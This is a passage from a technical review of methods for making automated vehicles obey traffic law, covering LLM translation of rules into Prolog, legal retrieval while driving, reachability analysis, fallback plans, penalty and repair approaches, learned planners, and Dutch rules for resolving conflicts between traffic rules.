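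Rules encoded in deontic and defeasible logic still depend on measurement. The Queensland encoding represents "The driver overtakes to the left of the vehicle" as a single symbol, and the software has to determine from positions and speeds when it is true. That requires the same predicates and thresholds as before, and a way to handle time. Defeasible rules are therefore suited to determining which duty applies, and temporal formulas to checking whether the trajectory fulfils it. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a design that would allow this division. It keeps the rules in a separate component, which supplies the legal requirements for the current situation to the vehicle's own decision-making system, which may be proprietary and opaque.

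## Using language models to translate and look up traffic rules

The hand-made encodings cover three to nine rules each. A driverless taxi company needs far more, and every new state or city adds its own. The rules also keep changing. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* that a vehicle has to switch to an amended requirement on the date it takes effect. By then, an engineer must have found every formula that the amendment affects, including those in which the amended section is only an exception to another rule. Court decisions add more rules. One set of German rulings on a single road marking, the solid white line, yielded twenty.

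Much of this work is the same for every manufacturer, so a shared database could save them from repeating it. The Federal Highway Administration, the US agency for road infrastructure, planned to review existing traffic-law databases, build a prototype and run a trial in simulation. According to Manas and colleagues, work on the prototype began in 2021. A separate playbook from the agency proposes that a working group of stakeholders write a voluntary specification for traffic regulation data and eventually pass it to a standards body. A database that records where and from what date each provision applies would make the current law easy to find, but someone would still have to turn the text into conditions that software can check.

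Language models could translate traffic rules in advance, so that people can review the result before any vehicle uses it. They could also look up and interpret the legal text while the vehicle drives.

### Translating rules in advance

In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could translate rules without human help into Prolog, a programming language built from facts and if-then rules. They first translated the twenty solid-line rules from German into English, keeping the legal phrasing. GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model now well behind the best, then turned each rule into Prolog.

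They compared three methods. In the first, direct translation, the model received the rule as written and nineteen examples of other rules with their Prolog versions. The second was the same except that the rules were in controlled English, a restricted form with fixed phrases for duties and permissions, so much of the interpretation was already done. The third used no examples and instructed the model to work in four stages. In all three, the model received a list of sixty predicates from earlier manual encodings and could add its own.

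One of the twenty rules forbids a driver on a road with a solid white line to use the oncoming lane when overtaking. In the first stage, the model breaks the sentence into parts: the driver is the agent, overtaking is the action, using the oncoming lane is the method, and the rule is a prohibition with no exception. It also lists facts that the sentence takes for granted, for instance that the line separates traffic in opposite directions. In the second stage, it describes the scene in plain words, with a slower vehicle ahead that the driver could pass only by crossing the line. The third stage produces a Prolog clause, shown here with shorter variable names:

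```
prohibited(overtake(D, V)) :-
    driving_on(D, L1), driving_on(V, L1),
    adjacent(L1, L2), oncoming_lane(L2, L1),
    separated_by_line(L1, M, L2), solid_white(M),
    do_by(overtake(D, V), use_lane(D, L2)).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and the commas between conditions mean "and". Under this clause, driver D must not overtake vehicle V if both are in lane L1, the adjacent lane L2 carries oncoming traffic, a solid white marking M separates the two lanes, and D would use L2 to overtake. Without the last condition, the clause would ban all overtaking on such a road, even where there is room to pass without touching the marking, which another of the twenty rules allows. In the fourth stage, the model prints the clause with the earlier steps and a short explanation, so a reviewer can trace each condition back to the sentence.

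The four-stage method translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly, compared with 12 for direct translation and 11 for controlled English. Human assessors counted a translation as correct if the code ran and kept the rule's meaning.

| Rule | Content | Methods that got it right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | If the lane is too narrow to overtake without crossing the line, the driver must not start to overtake | none |
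| 11 | No stopping if it obstructs traffic or leaves less than 3 m to the line | controlled English |
| 17 | Crossing the line does not in itself break the separate ban on overtaking | none |
| 19 | No crossing a left-hand edge line to park on the verge | direct, controlled English |
| 20 | A pedestrian may trust that no vehicle comes from the left in the oncoming lane | none |

Zin and colleagues explain only the failure on rule 5, where no method captured that the narrow lane is the reason for the ban. Rules 17 and 20 may have failed because of their unusual form. One limits the scope of another prohibition, and the other concerns what a pedestrian may assume, so neither tells a driver what to do. The failure on rule 19 is harder to explain, since both simpler methods handled that rule.

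The ranking of the methods is uncertain because they were compared on only twenty rules. The four-stage method succeeded on four rules where direct translation failed, and direct translation succeeded on one where the four-stage method failed. That difference could easily be chance. All twenty rules concern the same marking, and most are short prohibitions. The model had more basic trouble with other material. It rendered "safe distance" as a predicate without a number. It tended to turn rules like "stop until the light turns green" into permanent bans, because Prolog has no built-in operators for time. It also didn't consistently record which of two conflicting rules takes precedence.

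TR2MTL, a 2024 framework by Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, avoids the problem with time by translating rules into metric temporal logic. It also guides the model through the translation step by step, but a person reviews the formulas. Zin and colleagues describe its accuracy on a curated set of traffic rules as strong. They meant their own method to remove the need for a reviewer, but it got a quarter of the rules wrong, so someone still has to check them all.

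A stronger model has not removed this need either. In a paper in the *Local Proceedings of the 20th International Workshop on Juris-Informatics* (2026), Fungwacharakorn, Zin and Satoh gave Gemini 3.0 some of the same rules, each with three candidate translations, one by a person and two by an earlier model. Gemini scored every condition on how closely it matched the legal wording and how well it connected to the rest of the clause, then assembled an improved version. The paper demonstrates the method on two rules and gives no accuracy rate.

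One of them forbids crossing the solid line, even to turn left. Gemini left out the condition about turning left, which arguably produced the best version, because a ban on all crossing already covers left turns. The paper treats the omission as a shortcoming. Of the other candidates, two banned crossing only when the driver was turning left, and the third banned it except when turning left, the opposite of the law. A score for matching the wording can therefore favour a clause that gets the law wrong. This supports the conclusion of Fungwacharakorn and colleagues that a person should stay involved, though they don't give this reason.

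### Looking up the law while driving

*Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that keeps the law as text and searches it during the drive. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, describes what the cameras show and writes a search query. A retrieval program then looks for legal passages with a similar meaning, first by paragraph and then by sentence, and returns the five closest sentences. For Boston, the collection contained city traffic rules, part of the Massachusetts traffic statute, two chapters of the state driver's manual, twelve court cases and ten unwritten norms, such as taking turns where a lane ends.

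GPT-4o next picks out the relevant sentences and sorts them into mandatory rules and safety guidelines. It checks each available action, such as going forward while slowing down, against both groups. An action is compliant if it breaks no mandatory rule, and safe if it breaks no guideline either. The system selects actions that are both compliant and safe, and cites the rules it used.

Cai and colleagues ran three tests:

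- **Written scenes.** They described 30 situations, which gave 76 pairs of a scene and an action. The model judged 82% of the pairs correctly from its own knowledge and all of them with retrieval.
- **Recorded scenes.** From nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving in Boston and Singapore, they picked 35 samples in which traffic rules mattered. The system got 32 right.
- **On the road.** The system ran in a vehicle around the UCLA campus with California's rules loaded, while a human drove. They report good performance and two example scenes, but no error rate.

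The perfect score on the written scenes is less impressive because the researchers found those scenes by reading Boston's regulations and the driving manual, so the collection was likely to contain the answers. The answer key also does not always separate law from advice. In one scene, the vehicle passes a T-junction on the through road at constant speed. The system retrieved a sentence from the manual advising drivers who have the right of way to make sure others are yielding. It then classified the vehicle as non-compliant, and the key counts this as correct.

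The system is easy to adapt to another place. For a scene in Singapore, Cai and colleagues swapped the documents, and the model correctly rejected a right turn on red, which is legal in Boston. This is a single, fairly easy example, because traffic in Singapore keeps left, so a right turn crosses the oncoming lanes.

Response time is a further limit. An answer with a full explanation takes 2 seconds on average, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 28 metres. An answer with only the verdict and rule numbers takes 0.67 seconds. Cai and colleagues consider these response times short enough for high-level decisions made about once a second, but only the short answers are that fast.

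Larger tests show how often the search itself goes wrong. Jian and colleagues split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, which road situations each one covers. Without help, it found 96% of the correct situations, but only 19% of those it named were correct. For example, it often added "crosswalk" when a provision only mentioned traffic lights. Ordinary retrieval raised the share of named situations that were correct to 40%. Their own method, which trains a short prompt for each of 227 categories of road situation, raised it to 76% and still found 95% of the correct situations.

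Jian and colleagues then had the model write what the driver must and must not do in each scene. Their method scored 0.73 out of 1 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, about twice as high as the best alternative. These scores measure how many words the output shares with a reference answer, which is a poor test of legal accuracy because phrases with opposite meanings, such as "overtake" and "do not overtake", can share words.

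Finding one applicable provision is often not enough. *An Ontology-Guided Multi-Anchor Graph Retrieval Framework for Traffic Legal Liability Determination* (2026) introduces 200 expert-verified questions that each require several provisions. Its system allows the model to cite only the provisions it retrieves, at most eight. This guards against invented laws, but if the search misses an exception, the model is not allowed to cite it.

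Models also often fail to combine rules that they can apply individually. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions about traffic rules from five countries. The best, GPT-5 pro, answered 87% of questions about a single rule correctly, but only 44% when one rule required what another forbade. Guessing would give 25%, and human drivers scored above 98%. Replacing the images with text descriptions raised the 44% only to 47%, so misreading the images was not the main problem. In five smaller models, step-by-step prompting and retrieval together added 4 to 7 percentage points on average. Newer models may well do better, but these results suggest that access to the text of the rules may not be enough.

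The lookup can also happen before the drive. Jian and colleagues attached the derived requirements to a digital map covering more than 1,500 km of road in nine robotaxi regions of the United States and China. People can inspect such a map in advance, and the vehicle doesn't have to wait for a language model at a junction. For permanent rules, this seems better than looking them up during the drive.

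### Checking a translated rule

The easiest check is whether the code is well formed. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) automates this in a loop where one model writes the program, a second checks whether it matches the legal text, and a compiler checks the syntax. The loop repeats until both checks pass. A compiler cannot detect a wrong meaning. In one solid-line rule about lanes for going straight "or" turning left, direct translation produced "and", which is also valid code. The second model might catch such an error, but it can also make the same one.

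The next step is to check whether the translated rules conflict. One of the solid-line rules forbids crossing the line, while another permits it where the line only marks the edge of the carriageway. If the translated ban doesn't distinguish the two kinds of line, the code will both forbid and permit the same crossing. Software can search for such pairs. Ma and colleagues created their test questions this way, pairing rules that require and forbid the same type of action and asking a model whether both could apply at the same place and time. The rules must also use the same vocabulary, because software will treat "driving_on" and "travelling_on" as unrelated and miss a conflict between rules that use them.

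Test scenes with known answers can catch errors in a translated rule's meaning. In the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language* (NLL2FR, 2025), Sartor, Dal Pont and colleagues describe a procedure for translating Britain's *Highway Code* in which software applies each translated rule to sample vehicles. If a result is wrong, the model receives the error and the expected answer and tries again. An expert supervises the process, and the researchers compare the output with a handmade version.

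In one of their examples, Rule 175 requires drivers to stop behind the line unless the light is green, but a Llama model defined a compliant vehicle as one that must stop and faces a light that is not green. Under that definition, a vehicle driving through on green doesn't count as compliant, a mistake that a single test scene would reveal. Each rule needs at least one scene where a vehicle obeys it, one where a vehicle breaks it, one for each exception and one where the rule doesn't apply. Someone other than the translating model should supply the expected answers, or a misreading of the law will end up in both the rule and its test.

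Finally, a lawyer has to compare the translation with the law. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) tried a similar translation on Article 6 of the EU's data protection regulation and found that the model sometimes changed a rule's scope by simplifying or adding conditions. The model's paraphrases of the legal text also introduced ambiguity. The paper calls expert validation essential. A lawyer who doesn't read code can work from the scene description and explanation that the four-stage method prints, but the model writes those too, and they may not match the clause. The lawyer therefore also needs to see the results of the test scenes.

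### How many errors a traffic code can tolerate

In a code the size of the Chinese collection, which has 310 provisions, a model with 75% accuracy would get about 78 translations wrong. If reviewers caught nine out of ten errors, about eight would remain. With a model that was 95% accurate, the same review would leave one or two. Even at 99.9% accuracy, the chance of at least one error without review would be more than one in four.

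A faulty rule is also worse in a fleet than in one human driver, because every vehicle with that software repeats the mistake whenever the situation arises. For red lights, right of way, pedestrians and following distance, no known error is acceptable, and each rule should pass all four checks regardless of the model's average score. For rules that seldom apply and carry little danger, one error in a hundred seems tolerable, provided that the error makes the vehicle too cautious and the operator corrects it once found. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, about 300 randomly chosen rules would have to be tested without a single error.

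Looking up rules during the drive has to meet a stricter standard, because nobody reviews the answer before the vehicle acts on it. Cai and colleagues' system got 3 of 35 recorded scenes wrong. At that rate, a taxi that met twenty such scenes an hour would make nearly two wrong decisions in that time. A system with that error rate can alert the ADS to a rule missing from its encoded set, but it should not be able to override a rule that people have checked.

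## Building the rules into the planner

Once people have checked a formula, an engineer has to decide where in the planner to apply it. It can remove manoeuvres before planning starts, limit the trajectories that the planner may return, penalise unlawful trajectories, or check the finished trajectory. If the planner is trained on data, the formula can also shape its training. These options differ in what they guarantee, how much computing time they take and what the vehicle does when they fail, so a practical design usually needs more than one.

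### Removing unlawful manoeuvres first

A behaviour planner can remove unlawful manoeuvres from its options before it compares the rest. For example, it can rule out overtaking in a no-passing zone. This filtering takes almost no computing time.

Engineers can treat rules tied to a place and a time as obstacles. For example, they can represent a red light as a wall across the lane, so that the planner stops in front of it until the light turns green. Esterle and colleagues call this the traditional approach and note that it works for fixed rules but not for rules that involve several road users. Priority to the right, for instance, cannot be represented by a fixed wall, because the junction is closed only while another car is near, and that car's movement may depend on what the automated vehicle does.

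Removing a manoeuvre from the planner's options guarantees only that the planner won't choose it. The vehicle can still carry out a permitted manoeuvre unlawfully, such as by changing lanes into too small a gap. The method can also remove too many options. If a lorry breaks down beside a solid line and the planner has already deleted overtaking, the vehicle waits behind the lorry, and no later stage can restore the option.

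Software can shorten the rules in the same way. A general formula has to cover every junction and every combination of vehicles, but most of it is irrelevant in any one scene. If nobody is approaching from the right, the vehicle satisfies the priority-to-the-right rule whatever it does. In *Efficiently Ensuring Traffic Rule Compliance of Motion Plans by Incorporating Scenario Knowledge*, Lercher, Reisenberg and Althoff delete such parts automatically and prove that the shortened formula accepts exactly the same trajectories as the original in that scene. In ten scenes recorded at one junction without priority signs, this completely removed two of the four rules they tested, those on stop signs and on priority set by signs.

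### Reachability analysis, step by step

Reachability analysis applies the same idea to the vehicle's motion. Suppose a vehicle is 30 m before the stop line of a red light, driving at 10 m/s, and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² or brake at up to 5 m/s².

1. The software starts from the vehicle's current position and speed, or from a small range around them to allow for measurement error.
2. It computes every state the vehicle could reach by the next time step. After one second, the vehicle could be anywhere from 7.5 to 11 m further on, at 5 to 12 m/s.
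3. It discards the states in which the vehicle would hit something or break the formula.
4. It repeats the calculation from the states that remain. After three seconds the vehicle could have travelled between 10 and 39 m, so the software discards everything beyond 30 m.
5. If some states remain at every step, the planner searches for a trajectory within them. If none remain at some step, the vehicle has no lawful trajectory.

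The calculation has to extend far enough ahead. After three seconds, the vehicle could be 1 m before the line and still driving at about 12 m/s. That state is lawful, but the vehicle can no longer stop before the line. A plan that ended there would appear compliant but commit the vehicle to running the light.

Computing the exact set of reachable states takes too long, so programs compute a slightly larger one. If the larger set is empty, no compliant trajectory exists under the stated assumptions. If it isn't empty, there may still be no compliant trajectory, because the set may include states that a real vehicle cannot reach. The planner therefore has to find a trajectory and check it.

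Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have worked on this method for years. *Computing Specification-Compliant Reachable Sets for Motion Planning of Automated Vehicles* (Irani Liu and Althoff) labels parts of the reachable set by which predicates hold there, and uses the result to narrow the planner's search. *Specification-Compliant Reachability Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles Using On-the-Fly Model Checking* (Lercher and Althoff), a later paper, checks the temporal formula during the calculation, which discards many unlawful states early and splits the set only where the formula requires it.

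Computing time remains the main difficulty. Lercher and colleagues tested this newer method on 200 scenes recorded at one German motorway site, with two rules: keep a safe distance, and don't obstruct vehicles joining from a ramp. Each plan covered 2.4 seconds. The analysis failed to finish within 20 seconds in 124 scenes with the full formulas and in three with the shortened ones. In the 76 scenes where both versions finished, shortening the formulas made the analysis 12 times faster on average.

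That is a large improvement, but the slowest successful run still took 9 seconds. The program was a prototype running on a laptop, and a manufacturer could make it faster, but a production version would also have to handle far more than two rules.

### SanDRA: a language model proposes, the analysis checks

A planner can also test whole manoeuvres in this way. In *SanDRA*, the 2025 system from Munich that reuses the German safe-distance rule, a language model receives a written description of the scene and ranks three of twelve possible actions. Each action combines a change of speed (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a choice of lane (stay, left or right). Software turns each action into a formula. "Decelerate", for example, means braking by more than 0.2 m/s² throughout, and "left" means eventually reaching the left lane and staying there. Reachability analysis then tests the three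 actions in ranked order, and the vehicle takes the first one for which some reachable states remain.

In one German street scene, the vehicle was approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s, and the user had asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o's first suggestion was to accelerate into the right lane, but the reachable set became empty after 2.4 seconds because the car in front occupied all the remaining space. The second suggestion, to take the right lane at constant speed, also failed. The third, to slow down in the current lane, passed the collision check.

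Across 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one of the model's three suggestions was safe 99.8% of the time on average. This figure covers only collisions, because Lin, Illing and Althoff left the traffic rules out of that test. The software also used the other vehicles' recorded paths, so it did not have to predict how they would move.

In a harder test on a simulated motorway, the researchers compared versions of SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver that draws on a memory of past drives. Each system drove 90 runs of 30 steps in three levels of traffic. Some versions of SanDRA allowed for only the most likely movement of each vehicle, while others allowed for every movement considered possible.

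| System | Crashes in 90 runs | Steps with a safe distance | Steps without needless hard braking | Time in fallback | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 23 | 12–16 | 15–24 | – | 95–117 m |
| SanDRA, most likely movements, no rules | 18 | 17–23 | 20–22 | 7% | 94–114 m |
| SanDRA, most likely movements, with rules | 1 | 27–29 | 26–27 | 25–26% | 68–84 m |
| SanDRA, all possible movements, no rules | 0 | 20–25 | 14–16 | 4–8% | 86–114 m |
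| SanDRA, all possible movements, with rules | 0 | 28 | 23–25 | 26–27% | 70–86 m |

The ranges cover the three traffic levels. DiLu's step counts are low partly because a crash ended the run. "With rules" means the check included the rules on safe distance, needless hard braking and speed. Every version also had these rules in its written instructions, so the improvement came from checking them. Even the last version broke the braking rule in roughly one step in five and spent about a quarter of its time in an emergency fallback. Many runs began with the vehicle already too close to the one in front, so it had to brake first.

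The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o needed 5.56 seconds to answer, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 77 m. A smaller model running locally took 0.67 seconds. Testing all twelve combinations without a language model was faster than waiting for either model. The language model is therefore useful only for choosing a sensible action among the safe ones, and a simple ranking function might do that as well.

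### Hard constraints in the optimization

Many motion planners use optimization to find a trajectory that satisfies a set of constraints and minimizes an objective, which might combine delay, discomfort and steering effort. A speed limit is easy to include as one inequality per time step, but rules containing "or" are harder to include.

Suppose that another vehicle will be crossing the area where the two paths meet. While it is there, the automated vehicle must be either before the area or past it. Write s for the automated vehicle's position, s_in and s_out for the two ends of the area, and M for a very large distance:

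s ≤ s_in + M(1 − a)
s ≥ s_out − M(1 − b)
a + b ≥ 1

Here a and b can only be 0 or 1. If a is 1, the vehicle must be before the area, but if a is 0, the large M ensures that the first line has no effect. The last line requires at least one of the two conditions to hold. This is called a mixed-integer problem because it combines continuous variables, such as position, with variables that can only be whole numbers.

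Each time step needs its own a and b, so a crossing that lasts 30 steps adds 60 variables, which have 2⁶⁰ possible combinations. Solvers can rule out most combinations without trying them, but *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the worst case still grows exponentially. In three examples in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a planner of this kind took 0.7 to 2.4 seconds.

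When traffic rules are encoded as hard constraints, every trajectory the solver returns satisfies them. If no trajectory can, a solver with only hard constraints reports that the problem has no solution rather than returning the least bad trajectory, so the vehicle needs another source of instructions.

In the SanDRA street scene, for example, slowing down in the lane passed the collision check but failed once the software added the traffic rules. The vehicle was going too fast to restore a safe distance by braking gently, and the formula forbade hard braking without a reason.

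This conflict may come from the encoding rather than from German law. In the original Munich formula, the ban on hard braking does not apply while the gap is too small. In SanDRA's version, only the emergency fallback counts as a reason to brake hard. With the original exception, the vehicle could probably have braked lawfully.

Approximations can also rule out lawful trajectories. To keep the mathematics manageable, Lin and colleagues replaced the exact conflict area at a junction with a larger, simpler shape in the mixed-integer planner. For the priority rule, the planner then found no solution in a third of its attempts. Their own method, which doesn't need the simpler shape, avoided this problem. When a planner finds no solution, engineers should therefore check the encoding before concluding that the law was impossible to follow.

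### What a fallback plan does

In the Munich design, the ADS prepares a fail-safe trajectory in every planning cycle. The trajectory ends in a state where the vehicle can safely remain for as long as necessary. This can be a standstill or, on a motorway, steadily following another vehicle under a cruise controller proved correct.

The guarantee works by induction. The vehicle starts from a standstill in a safe place. In each later cycle, it adopts a new plan only if it also has a new fail-safe trajectory. If the planner finds no solution or runs out of time, the vehicle follows the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle, which the software has already checked. Lercher and colleagues can therefore accept occasional timeouts, which make the vehicle stop more often but never leave it without a plan.

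A fallback guards against collisions but can still break the law. The German regulations forbid stopping on a motorway, even on the hard shoulder, and an empty taxi stopped in a junction can obstruct other traffic. Frequent fallbacks also make the driving worse. In the version of SanDRA that allowed for all possible movements, adding the rules to the check cut the distance driven by 16 to 25%.

The alternative is minimum-violation planning, in which the vehicle keeps driving on the trajectory that breaks the rules least. Unlike a fail-safe stop, this requires ranking the rules.

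### Penalties in the cost

An engineer can avoid the problem of having no solution by turning the rule into a penalty. The planner may then break the rule, but each breach counts against the trajectory. As long as any drivable trajectory exists, the planner can return one. The penalty adds little computing time.

The method does not guarantee compliance, because the outcome depends on how the penalty compares with the other terms in the planner's objective function. Suppose the planner adds 5 points for each second of standing still and 20 points for each metre the vehicle strays over a solid line. Waiting behind a parked vehicle for the whole of an eight-second plan adds 40 points. Passing a parked car by moving 1 m into the oncoming lane adds 20, so the vehicle crosses the line. Passing a lorry by moving 2.5 m into the lane adds 50, so the vehicle waits, even though the law on the solid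 line is the same in both cases.

Raising the penalty to 50 points per metre would make the vehicle wait behind both, even if the car had broken down and would stay there all day. Halder and colleagues say such weights depend heavily on the situation and are laborious to tune.

A weighted sum can also make a reasonable compromise impossible to choose. For example, a planner might have three trajectories to choose from. One has no violation and 10 units of delay, another has 10 units of violation and no delay, and the third has 6 units of each. Whatever positive weights the engineer picks, one of the first two has a lower weighted sum than the third, so tuning the weights can't make the planner choose the compromise.

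Penalties suit preferences, such as keeping more than the minimum distance from a cyclist. A penalty alone is a poor choice for a red light, because other penalties combined may outweigh it.

### Rejecting or repairing a finished trajectory

A runtime monitor checks the trajectory after the planner has produced it, so it works with any planner, including a neural network whose inner workings nobody can inspect. If the monitor rejects every trajectory that breaks a formula, no such trajectory reaches the steering and brakes.

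Checking can still be slow. On the 200 motorway scenes, Lercher and colleagues had a monitor check 100 candidate trajectories against the two rules. The slowest case took 24 seconds with the full formulas and 4.3 seconds with the shortened ones. On average, the shortened formulas were 5.8 times faster, including the time needed to shorten them.

The greater weakness is that rejecting a trajectory gives the planner no guidance on what to do instead. A planner that takes no account of a rule may keep proposing unlawful trajectories. In one junction scene that Lin and colleagues tested, a planner that tries many candidate trajectories found no lawful one among its first 270 and needed 5,508 before one gave way to the other vehicle.

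Their alternative is to repair the trajectory. The software first finds when the plan would break the rule. A logic solver then looks for a part of the formula that would satisfy the rule if it became true, starting with the parts that seem easiest to change. The software estimates the latest moment at which braking, accelerating or steering could still make that part true. It keeps the plan unchanged up to that moment, uses reachability analysis to find the lawful states the vehicle can reach afterwards, and computes a new ending. Finally, it checks the repaired trajectory.

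In a stop-sign example, the vehicle would have crossed the stop line unlawfully 3 seconds into a four-second plan. The first option the solver returned depended on the past, so no manoeuvre could achieve it. The second was to keep the vehicle behind the stop line. The software kept the first 2.4 seconds of the plan and replaced the rest with braking to a halt.

| Rule that the plan broke | Repair | Replanning with mixed-integer constraints | Replanning by trying candidates |
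|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance and speed limit | 0.13 s | 1.71 s | 1.41 s |
| Stop sign | 0.09 s | 0.70 s | 0.22 s |
| Priority at a junction | 0.19 s | 2.40 s | 1.81 s |

Across 150 recorded scenes in which a human driver had broken a rule, repair took 0.114 seconds on average and less than 0.2 seconds in more than 96% of cases. That average is slightly too slow for a planner that runs ten times a second, though the program was mostly unoptimized Python. Another drawback is that branching off as late as possible tends to mean late, firm braking.

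The group also tested the method on a Volkswagen minibus whose planner did not account for stop signs. With repair, the minibus stopped at the line, but it waited about 5 seconds rather than the required 3 because the sensor software was slowing down the computer.

Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) built *REDriver*, a similar layer for Baidu's Apollo software, and tested it on violations of Chinese traffic law. When a plan comes close to breaking a rule, REDriver adjusts the trajectory in the direction that most improves its robustness. They report significantly better compliance with minimal extra computing time. This approach is probably better at small corrections, such as slowing down earlier, than at finding a different manoeuvre.

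Repair cannot help if no lawful trajectory exists. In that case, Lin and colleagues would use a fail-safe or minimum-violation plan.

### Learned planners and rule-based rewards

Learned planners usually acquire traffic rules indirectly. In imitation learning, a neural network learns to copy recorded or simulated driving. In reinforcement learning, it drives in a simulator and learns to increase the score, or reward, it receives. A rule-based reward adds points for satisfying a formula or deducts them for violating it, and robustness is an obvious measure to use. Mehdipour and colleagues cite a project that did this with a small set of road rules.

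Nearly all the computing happens in training, so the finished planner is fast. But training typically provides no formal guarantee, as Halder and colleagues note. Like a cost function, the reward adds up competing goals, and an engineer can't simply change one weight after training. A badly designed reward may teach the vehicle to avoid junctions or stand still, because a vehicle that never enters a junction breaks no junction rules. The planner is also weak in rare situations, which may have come up only a few times in training.

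Recent tests suggest that learned planners obey few traffic rules unless someone adds them explicitly. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich et al., 2026) contains 5,800 simulated tests covering 34 traffic signs, on road layouts from Moscow. A vehicle passes a test only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination. The researchers then added constraints to the same planners, such as hard braking before a stop line.

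| Planner | How it works | Passed without sign rules | Passed with added constraints | Collisions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | formula for following the car ahead | 7.2% | 76.9% | 21% → 16% |
| PPO | reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 77.4% | 28% → 17% |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 2.9% | 80.0% | 21% → 13% |
| PlanT-2 | imitation learning | 5.9% | 67.3% | 43% → 29% |

These planners received no information about the signs, and the tests deliberately encouraged violations, for example by making the forbidden street the shortest route. Their low scores therefore don't mean that they would break the law at nine out of ten real signs. But CaRL's results do show the effect of leaving the rules out of the reward. Its training rewarded it for completing routes, and without the constraints it reached its destination in 74% of tests, more often than the other three planners,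 but had the lowest pass rate.

Smirnova and colleagues also retrained PlanT-2 by imitation learning on about 29,000 examples of lawful driving, this time with the signs as input. Its pass rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%, and it had fewer collisions than any other planner in the table. It broke the sign's rule in only 3.4% of tests, and in another 24.7% it obeyed the sign but failed to arrive. It complied least often at crosswalks and roundabouts, at about 81%, where it had to respond to other road users as well as the sign. Because the retraining used imitation learning, these results aren't evidence for rule-based rewards.

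These planners received a finished description of the scene. End-to-end planners, which go from camera images to a trajectory, must also read the signs. Ma and colleagues tested two of them, UniAD and VAD, on fifteen short simulated routes that combined several rules. UniAD's driving score fell from 45.8 on the standard benchmark to 27.6, and VAD's from 42.4 to 26.7. The new routes also had more difficult traffic, so the rules may not account for the whole drop.

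Part of the explanation may be that learned planners pick up shortcuts. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) cites findings that some planners copy the expert driver's previous action or rely heavily on the vehicle's own current motion. Such a planner can score well on ordinary roads, where the next moment usually resembles the last, without learning what a stop sign requires. Some earlier systems, including SafetyNet and InterFuser, therefore check or constrain the network's output with handwritten rules. The results with added constraints support this design, at least when the software knows which sign applies.

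### What every guarantee assumes

All these methods depend on the ADS perceiving the scene correctly. When Smirnova and colleagues hid the identity of the signs from the retrained planner, its compliance in a sample of 580 tests fell from 90% to 29%. A formal check has the same weakness, because it can only prove compliance with the signs in the perception system's output.

Reachability analysis can allow for limited measurement errors. Althoff and Dolan, in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, start from a range of possible states and include sensor noise in the calculation. The analysis can then account for a car that is half a metre from its measured position, but not for a pedestrian the sensors missed.

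The guarantees also depend on assumptions about other road users. With no traffic rules in the check, SanDRA crashed in 18 of 90 runs when it considered only their most likely movements, and in none when it allowed for all possible ones. But even "all possible movements" assumes a maximum acceleration, for example, and that other drivers follow certain rules. Althoff and colleagues argue that a vehicle's compliance is fully controllable unless other road users break the rules, but on real roads they often do.

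An engineer can relax these assumptions, but the vehicle then has fewer places to go. If the software assumed that any approaching car might run a red light, the vehicle would often have to wait at a green light.

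## Where traffic rules conflict, and what the law says then

When a planner finds no lawful trajectory, the rules may have been encoded wrongly, as probably happened with SanDRA's ban on hard braking. But a traffic rule can also truly conflict with another rule, with safety, with the need to keep moving, or with how everyone else drives. Depending on the conflict, the law may offer a written exception, a principle for ranking the rules, a defence of necessity, or only the chance that a police officer will not enforce the rule.

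### Two rules that require different things

Dutch law forbids drivers to block junctions but also requires them to follow police officers' instructions. If an officer signals a car to stop in the middle of a junction, the driver has to break one of the two rules. Article 84 of the Dutch traffic regulations resolves this conflict by giving officers' instructions priority over signs and rules, as Prakken explains in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, a 2017 case study of Dutch law.

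The Dutch regulations contain several such priority articles. Signs override general rules, temporary signs override permanent ones, and traffic lights override signs about giving way. When two speed limits apply, the lower one counts. Engineers can encode these articles directly.

Lawyers resolve many other conflicts with two general principles. One is that a specific rule prevails over a general one. Dutch drivers must give way to traffic from the right at a junction, but they must also give way to trams, so a tram goes first even when it comes from the left. The other is that a rule from a higher source prevails over one from a lower source, so an act of parliament prevails over regulations made under it.

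Courts have to settle the conflicts that the regulations leave unresolved. A Dutch driver who reverses, changes lanes or pulls out of a driveway must give way to all other traffic, which can conflict with the ordinary priority rules. In 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court held that this duty overrides all the others. That answer is not in the regulations, so an engineer who encoded only the regulations would have missed it.

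Prakken suggests encoding such rules in two steps. An engineer first copies the structure of the legal text, with short rules and separate priorities, so that a lawyer can compare the two. A program then converts the priorities into explicit exceptions. His example is the Dutch duty to keep right, which does not apply in a motorway traffic jam and gives way to an officer's instructions. After the conversion, the rules read roughly as follows:

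```
IF driving on a public road
   AND NOT in a traffic jam on a motorway
   AND NOT directed to another lane by an officer
THEN keep to the right-hand lane

IF in a traffic jam on a motorway
   AND NOT directed to another lane by an officer
THEN there is no duty to keep to the right-hand lane
```

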